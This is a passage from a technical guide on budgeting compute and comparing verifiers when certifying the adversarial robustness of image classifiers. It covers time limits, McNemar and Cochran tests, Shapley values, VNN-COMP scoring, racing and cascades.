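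The organisers cap the sum of the time limits because they pay for the machines and can't know how quickly each verifier will finish. A verifier that enters every 2026 benchmark can use up to 147.5 hours. A researcher who can estimate the mean time per image, c(T), doesn't need to plan for the worst case and can usually include many more images than the budget divided by T.

### Unresolved images use most of the time

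In their work on stopping runs early, Kaulen and colleagues measured the GPU time that α,β-CROWN used on 11 benchmarks with a 600-second limit. The last column below assumes that every unresolved run lasted the full 600 seconds.

| Benchmark | Data and training | Radius | Unresolved | GPU hours | On unresolved runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | MNIST, standard | 0.026 | 92 of 960 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
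| 8×100 | MNIST, standard | 0.026 | 180 of 947 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Conv Small | MNIST, standard | 0.12 | 1 of 980 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Conv Big | MNIST, certified | 0.3 | 11 of 929 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ResNet 2B | CIFAR-10, adversarial | 2/255 | 84 of 703 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Marabou | CIFAR-10, standard | 0.012 | 307 of 500 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Oval21 | CIFAR-10, certified | Varies | 290 of 500 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| SRI ResNet A | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Varies | 302 of 500 | 51.7 | 50.3 |
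| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1/255 | 249 of 500 | 41.9 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial and certified | 1/255 | 139 of 500 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Adversarial and certified | 1/255 | 79 of 500 | 14.6 | 13.2 |

On the Marabou benchmark, which shares its name with a verifier, the 307 unresolved instances account for up to 51.2 of the 51.7 GPU hours. On CIFAR-100, 139 unresolved instances account for up to 23.2 of 24.7 hours. These are upper estimates because they count every unresolved run as lasting until the time limit, and some stop earlier. On Conv Big, 11 runs to the limit would have taken 1.83 hours, more than the 1.50 hours that all 929 instances took, so the table shows the 1.50-hour total instead.

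With a much shorter time limit, the verifiers would have solved nearly as many of the Marabou instances. Kaulen and colleagues recorded progress every ten seconds, and the verifiers they tested each solved only 11 to 15 of these instances after the first ten seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 193 in total, so it solved at least 178 within ten seconds. With a ten-second limit, it would have taken at most 1.4 GPU hours to run all 500 instances. In the other 50 hours, it solved no more than 15 instances, which reduced the unresolved share from about 64% to 61%.

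On the 5×100 network, by contrast, the unresolved runs accounted for at most half of the total running time. The 868 solved instances took at least 67 seconds each on average, probably because α,β-CROWN was set to spend up to the first 240 seconds on an exact optimisation method that is practical only for small networks. A ten-second limit would have left many of these instances unresolved.

### How the radius, the network and its training change the cost

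Instances are usually hardest at radii near the point where an image stops being robust. Bosman and colleagues attribute most of the failed queries in their radius searches to this region, and Wang and colleagues' timeouts also peaked at intermediate radii. Two benchmarks in the table use a separate radius for each image to make the instances difficult. The Oval21 procedure searches for a radius at which both an attack and a fast incomplete verifier fail. The SRI ResNet procedure finds the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, up to a maximum of 0.005, and uses 70% of it. α,β-CROWN left 58% of the Oval21 instances and 60% of the SRI ResNet instances unresolved.

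The two fully connected MNIST networks in the table had the same type of training and were tested at the same radius, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of network size. Judging by their names, they have five and eight layers of 100 units. With the extra layers, the unresolved share rises from 9.6% to 19.0% and the mean time from 118 to 157 seconds per image.

Larger networks don't always take more CPU time to verify. When Bosman and colleagues searched for the largest safe radius of each image, a network with two layers of 256 units took 86 CPU hours for 199 images, one with four such layers took 1,022 hours for 197, and one with six took 948 hours for 195. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the difficulty mainly to the number of activations that behave non-linearly, which for ReLU networks means the unstable units. That number depends on the radius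 and the training as well as the network's size.

The training method affects how long verification takes. For one MNIST network, Bosman and colleagues found that two kinds of adversarial training increased the number of timeouts 69-fold and 59-fold. Certified training can make verification faster because it trains the network to have tight bounds. One such method, DiffAI, reduced verification time for a small convolutional network. Conv Big in the table was also trained with DiffAI, and α,β-CROWN needed only about six seconds per image, even though the radius of 0.3 was more than ten times the radius used for the two fully connected networks.

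A time limit that suits one network can therefore be wasteful or far too short for another, even on the same images. The right limit also depends on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues gave each run an H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, while most 2026 contest entries ran on an A10G with 24 GB, so 100 seconds allows different amounts of computation in the two studies.

### Several verifier calls per image

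Some studies need more than one proof or counterexample per image. If an image requires m verifier calls, each with time limit T, it can take up to mT, so fewer images fit into the budget.

Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest safe radius. A binary search tests the middle radius, then moves up after a proof or down after a counterexample. It needs at most eight calls to the verifier if each one gives an answer. A timeout or memory error doesn't show which way to move, so the search has to try other radii. When calls ran one at a time, memory errors ended 39% of them, and the average number of calls rose to 12.7 per image.

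Running two calls in parallel reduced the average to 11.8 calls and used 12,750 CPU seconds per image, or about three and a half hours. The table compares different numbers of parallel calls, with a limit of one hour per call.

| Parallel calls | Calls per image | CPU time per image | Elapsed time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
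| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

Running two calls in parallel used 25% more CPU time than running one at a time but finished 31% sooner. A researcher who pays for CPU time would run one call at a time, while a researcher with a deadline might run eight in parallel. With two parallel calls, a budget of 20 CPU hours would cover only five or six images.

With two parallel calls, most of the 12,750 seconds went to calls that finished or that the search cancelled once the other call had made them unnecessary. There were only 0.17 timeouts per image, which took up about 600 seconds. A much shorter time limit would have lost many of the answers.

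The search covers all 200 radii, whereas 12 separate calls at fixed radii would cover only those 12. The search is worth its computing time if the study needs the whole curve, but takes too long if the study concerns a single radius.

Provable explanations can take hundreds of verifier calls. Such an explanation is a set of pixels chosen so that, as long as they keep their values, no change to the others within the radius can alter the predicted class. A single call can prove that a given set is sufficient, but showing that it contains no unnecessary pixel takes repeated calls, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes. A simple method checks, one pixel at a time, whether each can vary along with those already freed. For an MNIST image, that means 784 calls, which could take up to about 13 hours at 60 seconds each.

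*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* shows how quickly the feasible sample shrinks as networks grow. It averages results over 100 images for networks with only 20 ReLUs, 10 images for networks with about 25,000, and three for those with 230,000. Even with the paper's faster search, a standard explanation for the largest CIFAR-10 network took an average of 25,487 seconds, or just over seven hours. Three images are enough to show that the computation is possible, but too few to reliably estimate the average running time or explanation size for other images.

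The faster search tests groups of pixels, with a tenth of the normal time limit for each group call. A successful group call frees many pixels at once, but group calls often fail, so the short limit reduces the time spent on failures. When a call on a single pixel fails, the search goes through the remaining pixels one at a time.

The paper also relaxes the definition of an explanation. If the call for a pixel times out, the pixel stays in the explanation but may still vary in later calls. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and finding one ends a call early. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the time per image fell from seven hours to under two. Across all the comparisons, the explanations grew by less than 3%.

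Other methods reduce the number of verifier calls or the work in each one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that add up the outputs of small separate networks, one for each input feature. The number of calls its method needs grows only logarithmically with the problem size. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses information from earlier calls on the same image, since successive calls differ only in which pixels are fixed.

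The final average can also cover fewer images than were drawn. *FAME* (2026), another paper on explanations, took 100 images from each of two datasets but averaged its results only over those on which the network was not robust. A researcher planning such a study has to draw enough images to allow for these exclusions.

### A worked example with 20 hours

Suppose a researcher has 20 hours (72,000 seconds) on one machine to estimate the share of correctly classified images that are robust. Each image needs one call to the verifier, and the researcher can set the time limit at 60, 600 or 3,600 seconds. The shares of unresolved images and the mean running times in this example are invented.

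The aim is to make the final range for the robust share as narrow as possible. That range consists of the unresolved gap plus the sampling error at each end. The standard error of a share is at most 0.5/√n, so a cautious estimate of the total width is

W = g(T) + 2 × 1.96 × 0.5/√n = g(T) + 1.96/√n.

With a budget of B seconds, n is B/c(T).

| Limit | Unresolved | Mean cost per image | Images in 20 hours | Width from sampling | Total width |
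|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 25% | 19 s | about 3,800 | 3 points | 28 points |
| 600 s | 18% | 129 s | about 560 | 8 points | 26 points |
| 3,600 s | 14% | 593 s | 121 | 18 points | 32 points |

The 600-second limit gives the narrowest range. At 60 seconds, the sample is so large that sampling error hardly matters, but a quarter of the images remain unresolved. At 3,600 seconds, a smaller share remains unresolved, but the added sampling error from having only 121 images outweighs that improvement.

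If the researcher had planned with nT instead of the mean cost, they would have chosen the 60-second limit instead. Dividing 72,000 seconds by limits of 60, 600 and 3,600 seconds gives 1,200, 120 and 20 images, with total widths of 31, 36 and 58 points. The researcher would also have used only a fraction of the budget.

Limits near the best one give almost the same total width. A limit of 300 seconds, for example, would leave about 20% of images unresolved and use an average of about 72 seconds per image, based on interpolation between the figures for 60 and 600 seconds. The budget would then cover about 1,000 images, and the total width would again be about 26 points.

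A researcher can also decide whether to raise a limit by looking at how often the verifier settles images that are still running. Setting the derivative of W to zero, and using the fact that c(T) grows at the rate g(T), shows that a longer limit helps as long as

−g′(T)/g(T) > 0.98/√(B × c(T)).

The left side is the fraction of remaining images that the verifier settles per second. At a limit of 60 seconds, the right side is about 5% per minute. The verifier in the example settles about 8% of the remaining images in the next minute, so the limit should be longer. At 600 seconds, the right side is about 2% per minute and the verifier settles only about 1.4%, so the limit is slightly too long.

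### When a different limit is better

Larger budgets favour longer limits, because adding images reduces the sampling error but not the unresolved gap. With the figures above, the 60-second limit is the best of the three for budgets below about 11 hours, the 600-second limit from there up to about 113 hours, and the 3,600-second limit beyond that. With a two-hour budget, the width is 35 points at 60 seconds, 44 at 600 seconds and 70 at 3,600 seconds.

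The size of the test set can also force a longer time limit. If the network classifies 8,000 test images correctly, checking all of them for up to 60 seconds each would take about 42 hours. Any time left in the budget can then only be used to run the unresolved images for longer.

The best time limit also depends on how the solver times are distributed. On the Marabou benchmark, a 20-hour budget with a ten-second limit would cover at least 7,200 images and give a total width of about 67 points. With the 600-second limit that Kaulen and colleagues used, the same budget would cover 193 images and give a width of about 75 points. The shorter limit is better, but neither gives a useful estimate, because α,β-CROWN fails on most of these instances under both limits. A useful estimate would require a stronger verifier, a smaller radius or a network that is easier to verify.

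A researcher making a safety argument may care only about the lower end of the range. Suppose the verifier proves 45%, 50% and 52% of the images robust at the three limits in the worked example. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives lower ends of 43.4%, 45.9% and 43.1%, so the 600-second limit is still best. If the extra time produced mainly counterexamples, it would hardly raise the lower end, and the 60-second limit would be better.

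The statistical trade-off doesn't apply when each image matters individually, as with a set of road scenes that an engineer must approve. The researcher then has to run the verifier on each image until it reaches an answer or the budget runs out.

### Planning the run

A pilot run provides the figures needed to choose n and T:

1. Fix the network, radius, verifier and total budget.
2. Draw about 50 correctly classified images at random and set them aside from the main sample. Run the verifier on them with the longest limit that the budget reasonably allows, and record the outcome and time for each image.
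3. For each candidate limit T, calculate the share of pilot images unresolved at T and the average of min(t_i, T).
4. Divide the remaining budget by that average to get n, calculate the total width, and choose the limit with the smallest width.
5. Reduce n slightly to allow for runs that take longer than expected, then fix n, T and the random seed before starting the main run.

If the verifier works the same way whatever the time limit, one long pilot run is enough to evaluate every shorter limit, because the recorded times show which images the verifier would have settled by then. On the two fully connected networks that Kaulen and colleagues tested, however, α,β-CROWN could spend the first 40% of its time limit on exact optimisation, which is 240 seconds with a 600-second limit but only 24 seconds with a 60-second one. The long run would therefore not accurately predict the results of the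 short one. The researcher should then test the chosen limit on a few more pilot images.

The pilot should also run as many images at once on each machine as the main run will, because parallel runs share memory. Bosman and colleagues attribute the disappointing speed of 16 parallel calls partly to each call having less memory.

In the worked example, a pilot of 50 images with a 600-second limit would take about 1.8 hours. It would give only a rough estimate of the unresolved share. If nine images were unresolved, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 10% to 31%. That is usually precise enough to choose a time limit, because limits near the best one give almost the same total width.

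The running time of the main run is also uncertain. With a limit of 600 seconds, the time per image in the example has a standard deviation of about 230 seconds, since most images finish quickly and the rest use the full limit. A run of 560 images would take 20 hours on average but could easily take three hours more or less. Counting the pilot's time against the budget, the researcher could check about 430 images and have roughly a 97% chance of staying within it. The total width would rise only from 26 to 27 points.

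The pilot images should not count towards the final result, since they helped determine the settings. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, for example, tunes its search on test images that it leaves out of the evaluation. Published run times can sometimes replace part of the pilot. Le and Cao based their five-minute limit on the 2025 contest results. This works only if the networks, radii and hardware are similar.

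Fixing n in advance prevents a researcher from stopping when the percentage looks good, which would make the confidence interval misleading. Extending the time limit afterwards is less of a problem if it applies to every unresolved image, since new answers can only narrow the gap. Extending it only for images that seem likely to be robust would raise the verified share while leaving counterexamples undiscovered.

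If the budget runs out anyway, images still being verified should count as unresolved, like any other timeout. Processing the images in random order keeps the completed part of the sample representative.

### What to report

Readers need the following information to interpret the result and plan a similar study:

- The number of images drawn, the number left after each filter, and the number used in the pilot.
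- The time limit per call, the number of calls per image, and whether the limit refers to elapsed time or CPU time and includes start-up.
- The numbers of verified and falsified images, timeouts, and runs stopped by errors.
- The hardware, the number of runs sharing each machine, and the verifier's version and settings.
- The total computing time, with the time for the pilot and any tuning listed separately.
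- The outcome and running time for each image.

Tuning can take more CPU time than the main experiment. Bosman and colleagues list elapsed and CPU hours for each of their 12 MNIST networks. The searches with two parallel calls took 8,132 CPU hours, and testing the other numbers of parallel calls took another 23,128.

If a study reports the running time for each image, readers can recalculate its results at any shorter limit. They can then compare a study that had a limit of 600 seconds with an earlier one that stopped at 100 seconds without running the verifier again, provided the hardware is similar. The times also show whether the verifier was still settling images shortly before the limit, which indicates whether a longer run would be worthwhile.

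## Comparing verifiers or networks on the same small sample

Researchers often compare two verifiers or two networks on the same 100 images. To compare verifiers, they fix the networks, images, radius, time limit and hardware, and count the instances each verifier solves, by proof or counterexample. To compare networks, they fix the verifier and count only proofs, since a counterexample shows that the network is not robust on that image.

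### Why both sides need the same images

Suppose verifier A solves 80 of 100 instances and verifier B solves 72. If each ran on its own random sample, the variances of the two shares would add, giving the 8-point difference a standard error of 6.0 points. Two equally good verifiers would show a gap at least that large by chance about 18% of the time.

If both run on the same n images, the variance of the difference is

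[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2(p_AB − p_A × p_B)]/n,

where p_A and p_B are the shares that A and B solve and p_AB is the share that both solve. The last term is the covariance, counted twice. An image that is hard for one verifier is usually hard for the other, so the covariance is usually positive and the variance falls. A sample with unusually many hard images lowers both scores, and most of that bad luck cancels out in the difference.

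The table shows two ways in which the same totals of 80 and 72 could arise.

| Case | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 71 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3.1 points | 0.02 |
| Different strengths | 56 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 6.3 points | 0.27 |

Pairing halves the standard error when the two verifiers have similar strengths, but doesn't help when their strengths differ. In that case, both verifiers succeed on 56 of the same images, slightly fewer than the 57.6 expected by chance.

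### McNemar's test

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which the two sides disagree. Let b be the number that only A solves and c the number that only B solves. If the verifiers are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

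p = 2 × Σ (i from 0 to min(b, c)) (b + c)! / (i! (b + c − i)!) / 2^(b + c).

For a split of 9 to 1, the p-value is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024 = 0.021, and for 24 to 16 it is 0.27. With many disagreements, the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) gives nearly the same result, and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05.

Five disagreements that all favour A give p = 0.0625, and six give p = 0.031, so a lead of five instances or fewer never reaches the 5% level, however large the sample. A high p-value doesn't show that the verifiers are equal. In the second case, a rough 95% interval for A's lead runs from −4 to 20 points, so A could still be much better.

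Papers usually print only the two totals, which aren't enough to calculate the test. Authors need to publish b and c, or the outcome of every instance.

The same test works for two networks if b is the number of images verified only on the first and c the number verified only on the second. Pairing probably removes less variation here than it does between two similar verifiers, since Bosman and colleagues found that networks agree only moderately on which images are difficult. Unresolved images are a bigger problem. Suppose network A has 60 proofs and 40 counterexamples, while network B has 52 proofs, 33 counterexamples and 15 unresolved images. A leads by 8 proofs, but B could be robust on up to 67 images. McNemar's test can show that the verifier proves more on A, but the 15 images must be resolved to determine which network is more robust.

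### More than two verifiers or networks

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to k verifiers or networks. Let C_j be the number of images that verifier j solves, and R_i the number of verifiers that solve image i. Then

Q = (k − 1) × [k ΣC_j² − (ΣC_j)²] / (k ΣR_i − ΣR_i²).

Images that all or none of the verifiers solve do not affect Q. For k = 2, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c). If the verifiers are equally good, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

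Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, all solve the same 65 of 100 images and all fail on another 15. Of the remaining 20, A solves 15, B solves 7 and C solves 5. Thirteen of these 20 images are solved by exactly one verifier and seven by exactly two. Cochran's Q is 336/40 = 8.4, and p is 0.015, so the three verifiers probably differ.

After a significant Q, finding out which verifiers or networks differ requires a test of each pair. Three verifiers make 3 pairs, and 31 networks make 465. If all 31 networks were equally robust, about 23 of those pairs could still differ "significantly" at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs.

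### Eight verifiers, 79 networks

König and colleagues compared eight verifiers using 41 networks for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They ran every verifier with its default settings, as a practitioner without expert knowledge would.

With a one-hour limit, VeriNet solved 1,799 of the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks and nnenum solved 1,754, the two highest totals among the five CPU verifiers. They did not solve all the same instances, so when König and colleagues gave each verifier half an hour and counted an instance as solved if either one succeeded, the total rose to 1,817. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved 915 instances and VeriNet 841, but together they solved 963 with half an hour each.

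These totals limit how often the two verifiers can disagree. With an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together must have solved at least 1,817 instances, so VeriNet alone solved at least 63 and nnenum alone at least 18. All five verifiers together solved 1,913, so these two numbers can be at most 159 and 114. Even at those maximums, (b − c)²/(b + c) is 45²/273 = 7.4, so VeriNet's lead would be significant under McNemar's test.

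But the test assumes that instances are independent, and these come in blocks of 100 per network. Many failures affect whole networks at once. For example, most of Neurify's failures on MNIST occurred because it couldn't read the input format. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the 25 networks than to the 2,500 instances, and the p-value is too small. Comparing the totals for each network, or resampling whole networks, would be safer.

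In his thesis, König notes that even leading verifiers sometimes contradict each other on the same instance. A count of solved instances would include that instance for both verifiers.

### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

A verifier with a low total may still be useful if it solves instances that no other verifier can. König and colleagues measured this in two ways. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of verifier v is the number lost when v leaves the set:

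s(V) − s(V without v).

Near-duplicates score low on this measure, even if they solve many images. Suppose A and B solve the same 80 images and C solves 10 others. If A is removed, B still solves all 80, and vice versa, so A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, while C has 10.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the k verifiers could join the set:

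φ_v = (1/k!) × Σ (over all orders) [s(v and those before it) − s(those before v)].

In each order, only the first verifier that solves an instance gets credit for it. If m verifiers solve the instance, each of them comes first of them in 1/m of the orders, so each receives 1/m of a point. A and B therefore get 40 points each and C gets 10, which adds up to the 90 images solved.

The table gives both measures for the MNIST instances, as shares of the total over all five verifiers.

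| Verifier | Solved, of 2,500 | Share of marginal contributions | Share of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Neurify | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

VeriNet solved the most instances but has the smallest share of the marginal contributions. These shares represent few instances. VeriNet and nnenum together missed at most 96 of the 1,913 solvable instances, which only the other three verifiers solved, so Neurify's share of 0.25 corresponds to fewer than 40 instances.

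Among the GPU verifiers, β-CROWN, the core of α,β-CROWN, solved 2,247 MNIST instances and had the highest Shapley value. Its share of the marginal contributions was 0.00 because the other two verifiers together solved nearly every instance it did. Marginal contribution is the better guide for a user deciding whether to add a verifier to several they already have, but the number solved is more useful for choosing only one.

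A verifier can have a high Shapley value and still add little to the others. When König and colleagues analysed the 2022 contest, several GPU verifiers had substantial Shapley values even though β-CROWN did better than them on almost every instance. Results varied much more on their own larger set of networks, where β-CROWN led on MNIST but BaDNB led on CIFAR-10, with 2,332 instances to β-CROWN's 1,828. They attribute the difference mainly to their larger and more diverse set of networks, which had 79 compared with the contest's 17. Developers had also tuned their verifiers for the contest.

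### What can change a ranking

The order of the verifiers depends on choices that have little to do with the quality of their methods.

The ranking of verifiers can depend on what counts as success. Of the five CPU verifiers, nnenum solved the fewest of the CIFAR-10 instances but proved robustness for the most. König and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only proofs of robustness, because robustness percentages depend on them.

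Which verifier ranks first can depend on the time limit. On MNIST, the GPU verifier MN-BaB solved more instances than β-CROWN at first, but β-CROWN solved more within the hour. MN-BaB would have ranked first under a short enough limit. A plot of the number of instances solved against time shows where the ranking changes.

The ranking of verifiers can change with the radius. On MNIST, Marabou was well behind most of the other CPU verifiers at small radii but matched or beat them at the largest.

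König and colleagues estimated that a GPU machine costs 46.9 times as much to rent as a CPU machine, based on cloud prices of $2.176 and $0.0464 an hour. To equalize the cost, they cut the GPU verifiers' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved all but 2 of the 2,247 MNIST instances it had solved with the full hour, and the GPU verifiers stayed ahead on ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 networks with tanh activations, β-CROWN fell from 497 solved instances to 198. The researchers call the calculation illustrative because it depends on many assumptions about prices and machines.

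On a 2026 benchmark with no stated difficulty filter, SuperSimple solved 147 of 180 instances and the winner solved 152. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which filters out instances that CROWN proves easily, SuperSimple solved 33 of 200 and the winner solved 160. SuperSimple relies on CROWN for its proofs, so the filter removed most of the instances it could solve.

### How VNN-COMP scores verifiers

In VNN-COMP, a verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout, error or "unknown". The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, and add them up across benchmarks. As Kaulen and colleagues report, the 2025 contest dropped the speed bonus of earlier editions, and the 2026 contest did not bring it back, so speed within the time limit no longer affects the score.

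A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Answering gains points on average only if the verifier's probability of being right is above 15/16, or 93.75%. In 2026, nnenum and NeuralSAT each solved 183 of the 186 aircraft collision-avoidance instances, but one wrong answer reduced nnenum's score from 98.4 to 90.3. A last-minute bug in another entry, Agate, made its counterexamples invalid, and it finished with 955 incorrect results and a total score of 0.

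The penalty applies only to errors that someone detects, so a verifier can earn points for answers it has not proved. SobolBox samples inputs and reports robustness when it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". On the same aircraft benchmark, it received credit for 115 such answers and no penalties. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, two penalties cancelled the points from its 19 correct answers.

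Ladner and colleagues give the following results for the main track of the 2026 contest, which had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks.

| Verifier | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
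| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |

α,β-CROWN had also won every contest from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, which describes one of its newer components. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished behind both. It entered 11 benchmarks, compared with 19 for NNV and 13 for CORA, and every benchmark has the same weight. An instance is worth 8.3 points on the smallest benchmark, which has 12 instances, and 0.54 points on the aircraft benchmark, which has 186. In 2025, NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place under an alternative scoring scheme that the organisers considered.

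On several image benchmarks, the top two verifiers are too close to separate. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and Vibecheck solved 158. On the benchmark of networks with certified training, the result was 38 to 33 out of 60. Leads this small cannot be significant on McNemar's test, however the verifiers' disagreements were split. α,β-CROWN's lead of 56 over the whole track would be significant with any split. The contest therefore shows reliably which verifier solved more of these instances, but it gives much weaker evidence about which would do better on a new network, because the 24 benchmarks are not a random sample of verification problems.

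### Racing to find the most robust network

Comparing many networks is expensive if every one has to face every image. König therefore tested racing, a method already common in tuning machine-learning settings, which drops weak candidates along the way. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Start with all the networks as candidates, each with a score of 0.
2. Run the verifier on the first image for every candidate, and add 1 to a network's score if the verifier proves robustness. A misclassified image, a counterexample or a timeout adds nothing.
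3. Keep only the candidates that share the highest score.
4. Repeat with the next image until none are left, then choose at random among any networks still tied.

Because misclassified images stay in the sample, all the networks compete on the same 100 images.

In this version, the first image on which two candidates disagree decides the winner. If the images are in random order and the disagreements over all 100 split 9 to 1, the better network wins with probability 90%. If they split 24 to 16, that probability is only 60%.

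An established alternative, F-Race, drops a network only when there is statistical evidence against it. After each image, König's version applies Cochran's Q test, or McNemar's test once only two networks remain. If the result is significant, a further test identifies the weaker networks. This keeps a good network from being dropped because of one unlucky image, but weak networks take longer to eliminate. The 5% error rate applies to each test separately, so repeated testing can raise the risk of wrongly dropping a network over the whole race above 5%.

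### Checking the likeliest failures first

König's main addition is the order of the images. For each network, he calculated the margin Δ between its highest and second-highest class scores on each unaltered image, and the race starts with the images that have the smallest Δ. A small Δ suggests that the image lies close to a boundary between classes, where a small change is more likely to alter the answer. Calculating Δ takes one pass through the network per image, so the ordering adds almost no computation.

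On both datasets, images with counterexamples tended to have smaller margins than images with proofs, and the difference was significant under a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The margin is only a rough guide, because a network can misclassify an image with high confidence, which gives a large margin Δ to an image that is certain to fail. Since the labels are known, a researcher could put misclassified images first with no extra work.

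Random images do little to distinguish the candidate networks if most of them succeed on those images. Images near a boundary reveal fragile networks early, before the verifier has spent hours on them. However, König sorted the images separately for each network, so two candidates at the same step have usually been checked on different images. Comparisons during the race are therefore not paired, and the tests described above would not apply. Only networks that reach the end have been checked on the same full set.

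König tried the method on MNIST networks at ε = 0.04 and CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.008, with a limit of one hour per instance.

| Networks | Verifier | All networks on all images | Racing with sorted images | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 for MNIST | VeriNet | 1,380.93 CPU hours | 12.83 CPU hours | 108 times |
| 27 for CIFAR-10 | α,β-CROWN | 558.44 GPU hours | 13.18 GPU hours | 42 times |

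The MNIST race must have included at least 130 runs, because there were 31 on the first image and at least one on each of the other 99. Those runs averaged at most six minutes, compared with about 27 minutes in the full evaluation. Racing therefore saved time both by skipping runs and by avoiding many of the slowest ones.

The task was also easier with these networks than it might be with others. The verifier proved no image robust for 12 of the 31 MNIST networks and 15 of the 27 CIFAR-10 networks, so a race could drop these as soon as the verifier proved an image robust for any other network. Some of the MNIST networks were robust on all 100 images and could never fall behind. A race among ten similar networks from the same training method would probably save much less time and make more mistakes.

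### Regret

Regret measures how much robustness a user loses by choosing the wrong network:

R = r(best) − r(selected),

where r is the verified accuracy on the 100 images. If the best network scores 62% and the race selects one with 58%, the regret is 4 percentage points.

Racing with sorted images ended with zero regret on both datasets, as did every other method on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, simple racing in random order never ended with the best available network. König averaged the random-order results over 200 repetitions, but the sorted method has only one order per network, so it gives only one result per dataset.

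Zero regret means that the race selected the network with the highest score on these 100 images. Running every network on every image has zero regret by definition, but it can still select a network that is worse than another on the full test set. If two networks score 62% and 58% on 100 images, another sample could easily reverse their order.

### Why a partial score is not an estimate

Suppose a network is robust on 60 of the 100 images, and the race drops it after its 20 smallest-margin images, with 3 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Its score is then 3/20, or 15%, a quarter of the true figure. The score is too low because the smallest-margin images were tested first, and binomial confidence intervals don't apply because they assume a random sample. The 20 results do show that between 3 and 83 of the 100 images are robust, but that range is too wide to be useful.

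A random order doesn't fully solve the problem. The race drops a network just when its score has fallen behind, so the scores of dropped networks tend to be too low. These scores are useful for deciding where to spend computing time, but a table of robustness results should leave them out or mark them as incomplete.

The winning network was tested on all 100 images, so their order no longer affects its score. But it was selected for doing well on those images, which tends to make its score too high. To report how robust the network is, a researcher should verify it on a new random sample. This takes 100 runs for one network, compared with 3,100 for the full evaluation of the MNIST candidates.

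## Ways to verify more images for the same cost

Racing saves time by abandoning most networks partway, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants a full result for one network. That researcher has to reduce the average verification time per image.

### Cheap checks first

A cascade runs the cheapest method on every image and passes on only the images that it leaves unsettled:

1. Run the network once on each image and set the misclassified ones aside.
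2. Attack the rest. Each counterexample settles an image.
3. Compute fast bounds for the survivors. Each margin that stays above zero is a proof.
4. Run branch and bound on whatever remains, up to the time limit.

If n_j images reach stage j and each takes an average time T_j there, the total time is n₁T₁ + n₂T₂ + n₃T₃ and so on. In the earlier hypothetical network, the attack settles 2,400 of the 8,000 correctly classified images, the fast verifier settles 4,000, and 1,600 are left for branch and bound. If the three methods took 0.2, 1 and 300 seconds per image (invented figures), the total would be about 135 hours, nearly 99% of it spent on branch and bound. If the fast verifier left only 160 images, the total would fall to about 15 hours. Verifying a whole test set is therefore practical when few images reach the last stage, even if that stage is slow.

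Most leading complete verifiers already try an attack and quick bounds before they start splitting, so putting one of them behind a separate cascade saves little computing time. The cascade does improve sampling, because a researcher can run the cheap stages on the whole test set and draw a random sample only from the hard images that remain. If branch and bound verifies 50 of 100 hard images, the verified share is 50% + 20% × 50% = 60%, as before. Only the second term has sampling error, and that error is multiplied by 20%. The standard error is therefore about 1 percentage point, compared with 4.9 for 100 images drawn from all 8,000. A plain random sample would need about 1,900 images for the same precision, and nearly 400 of them would be hard.

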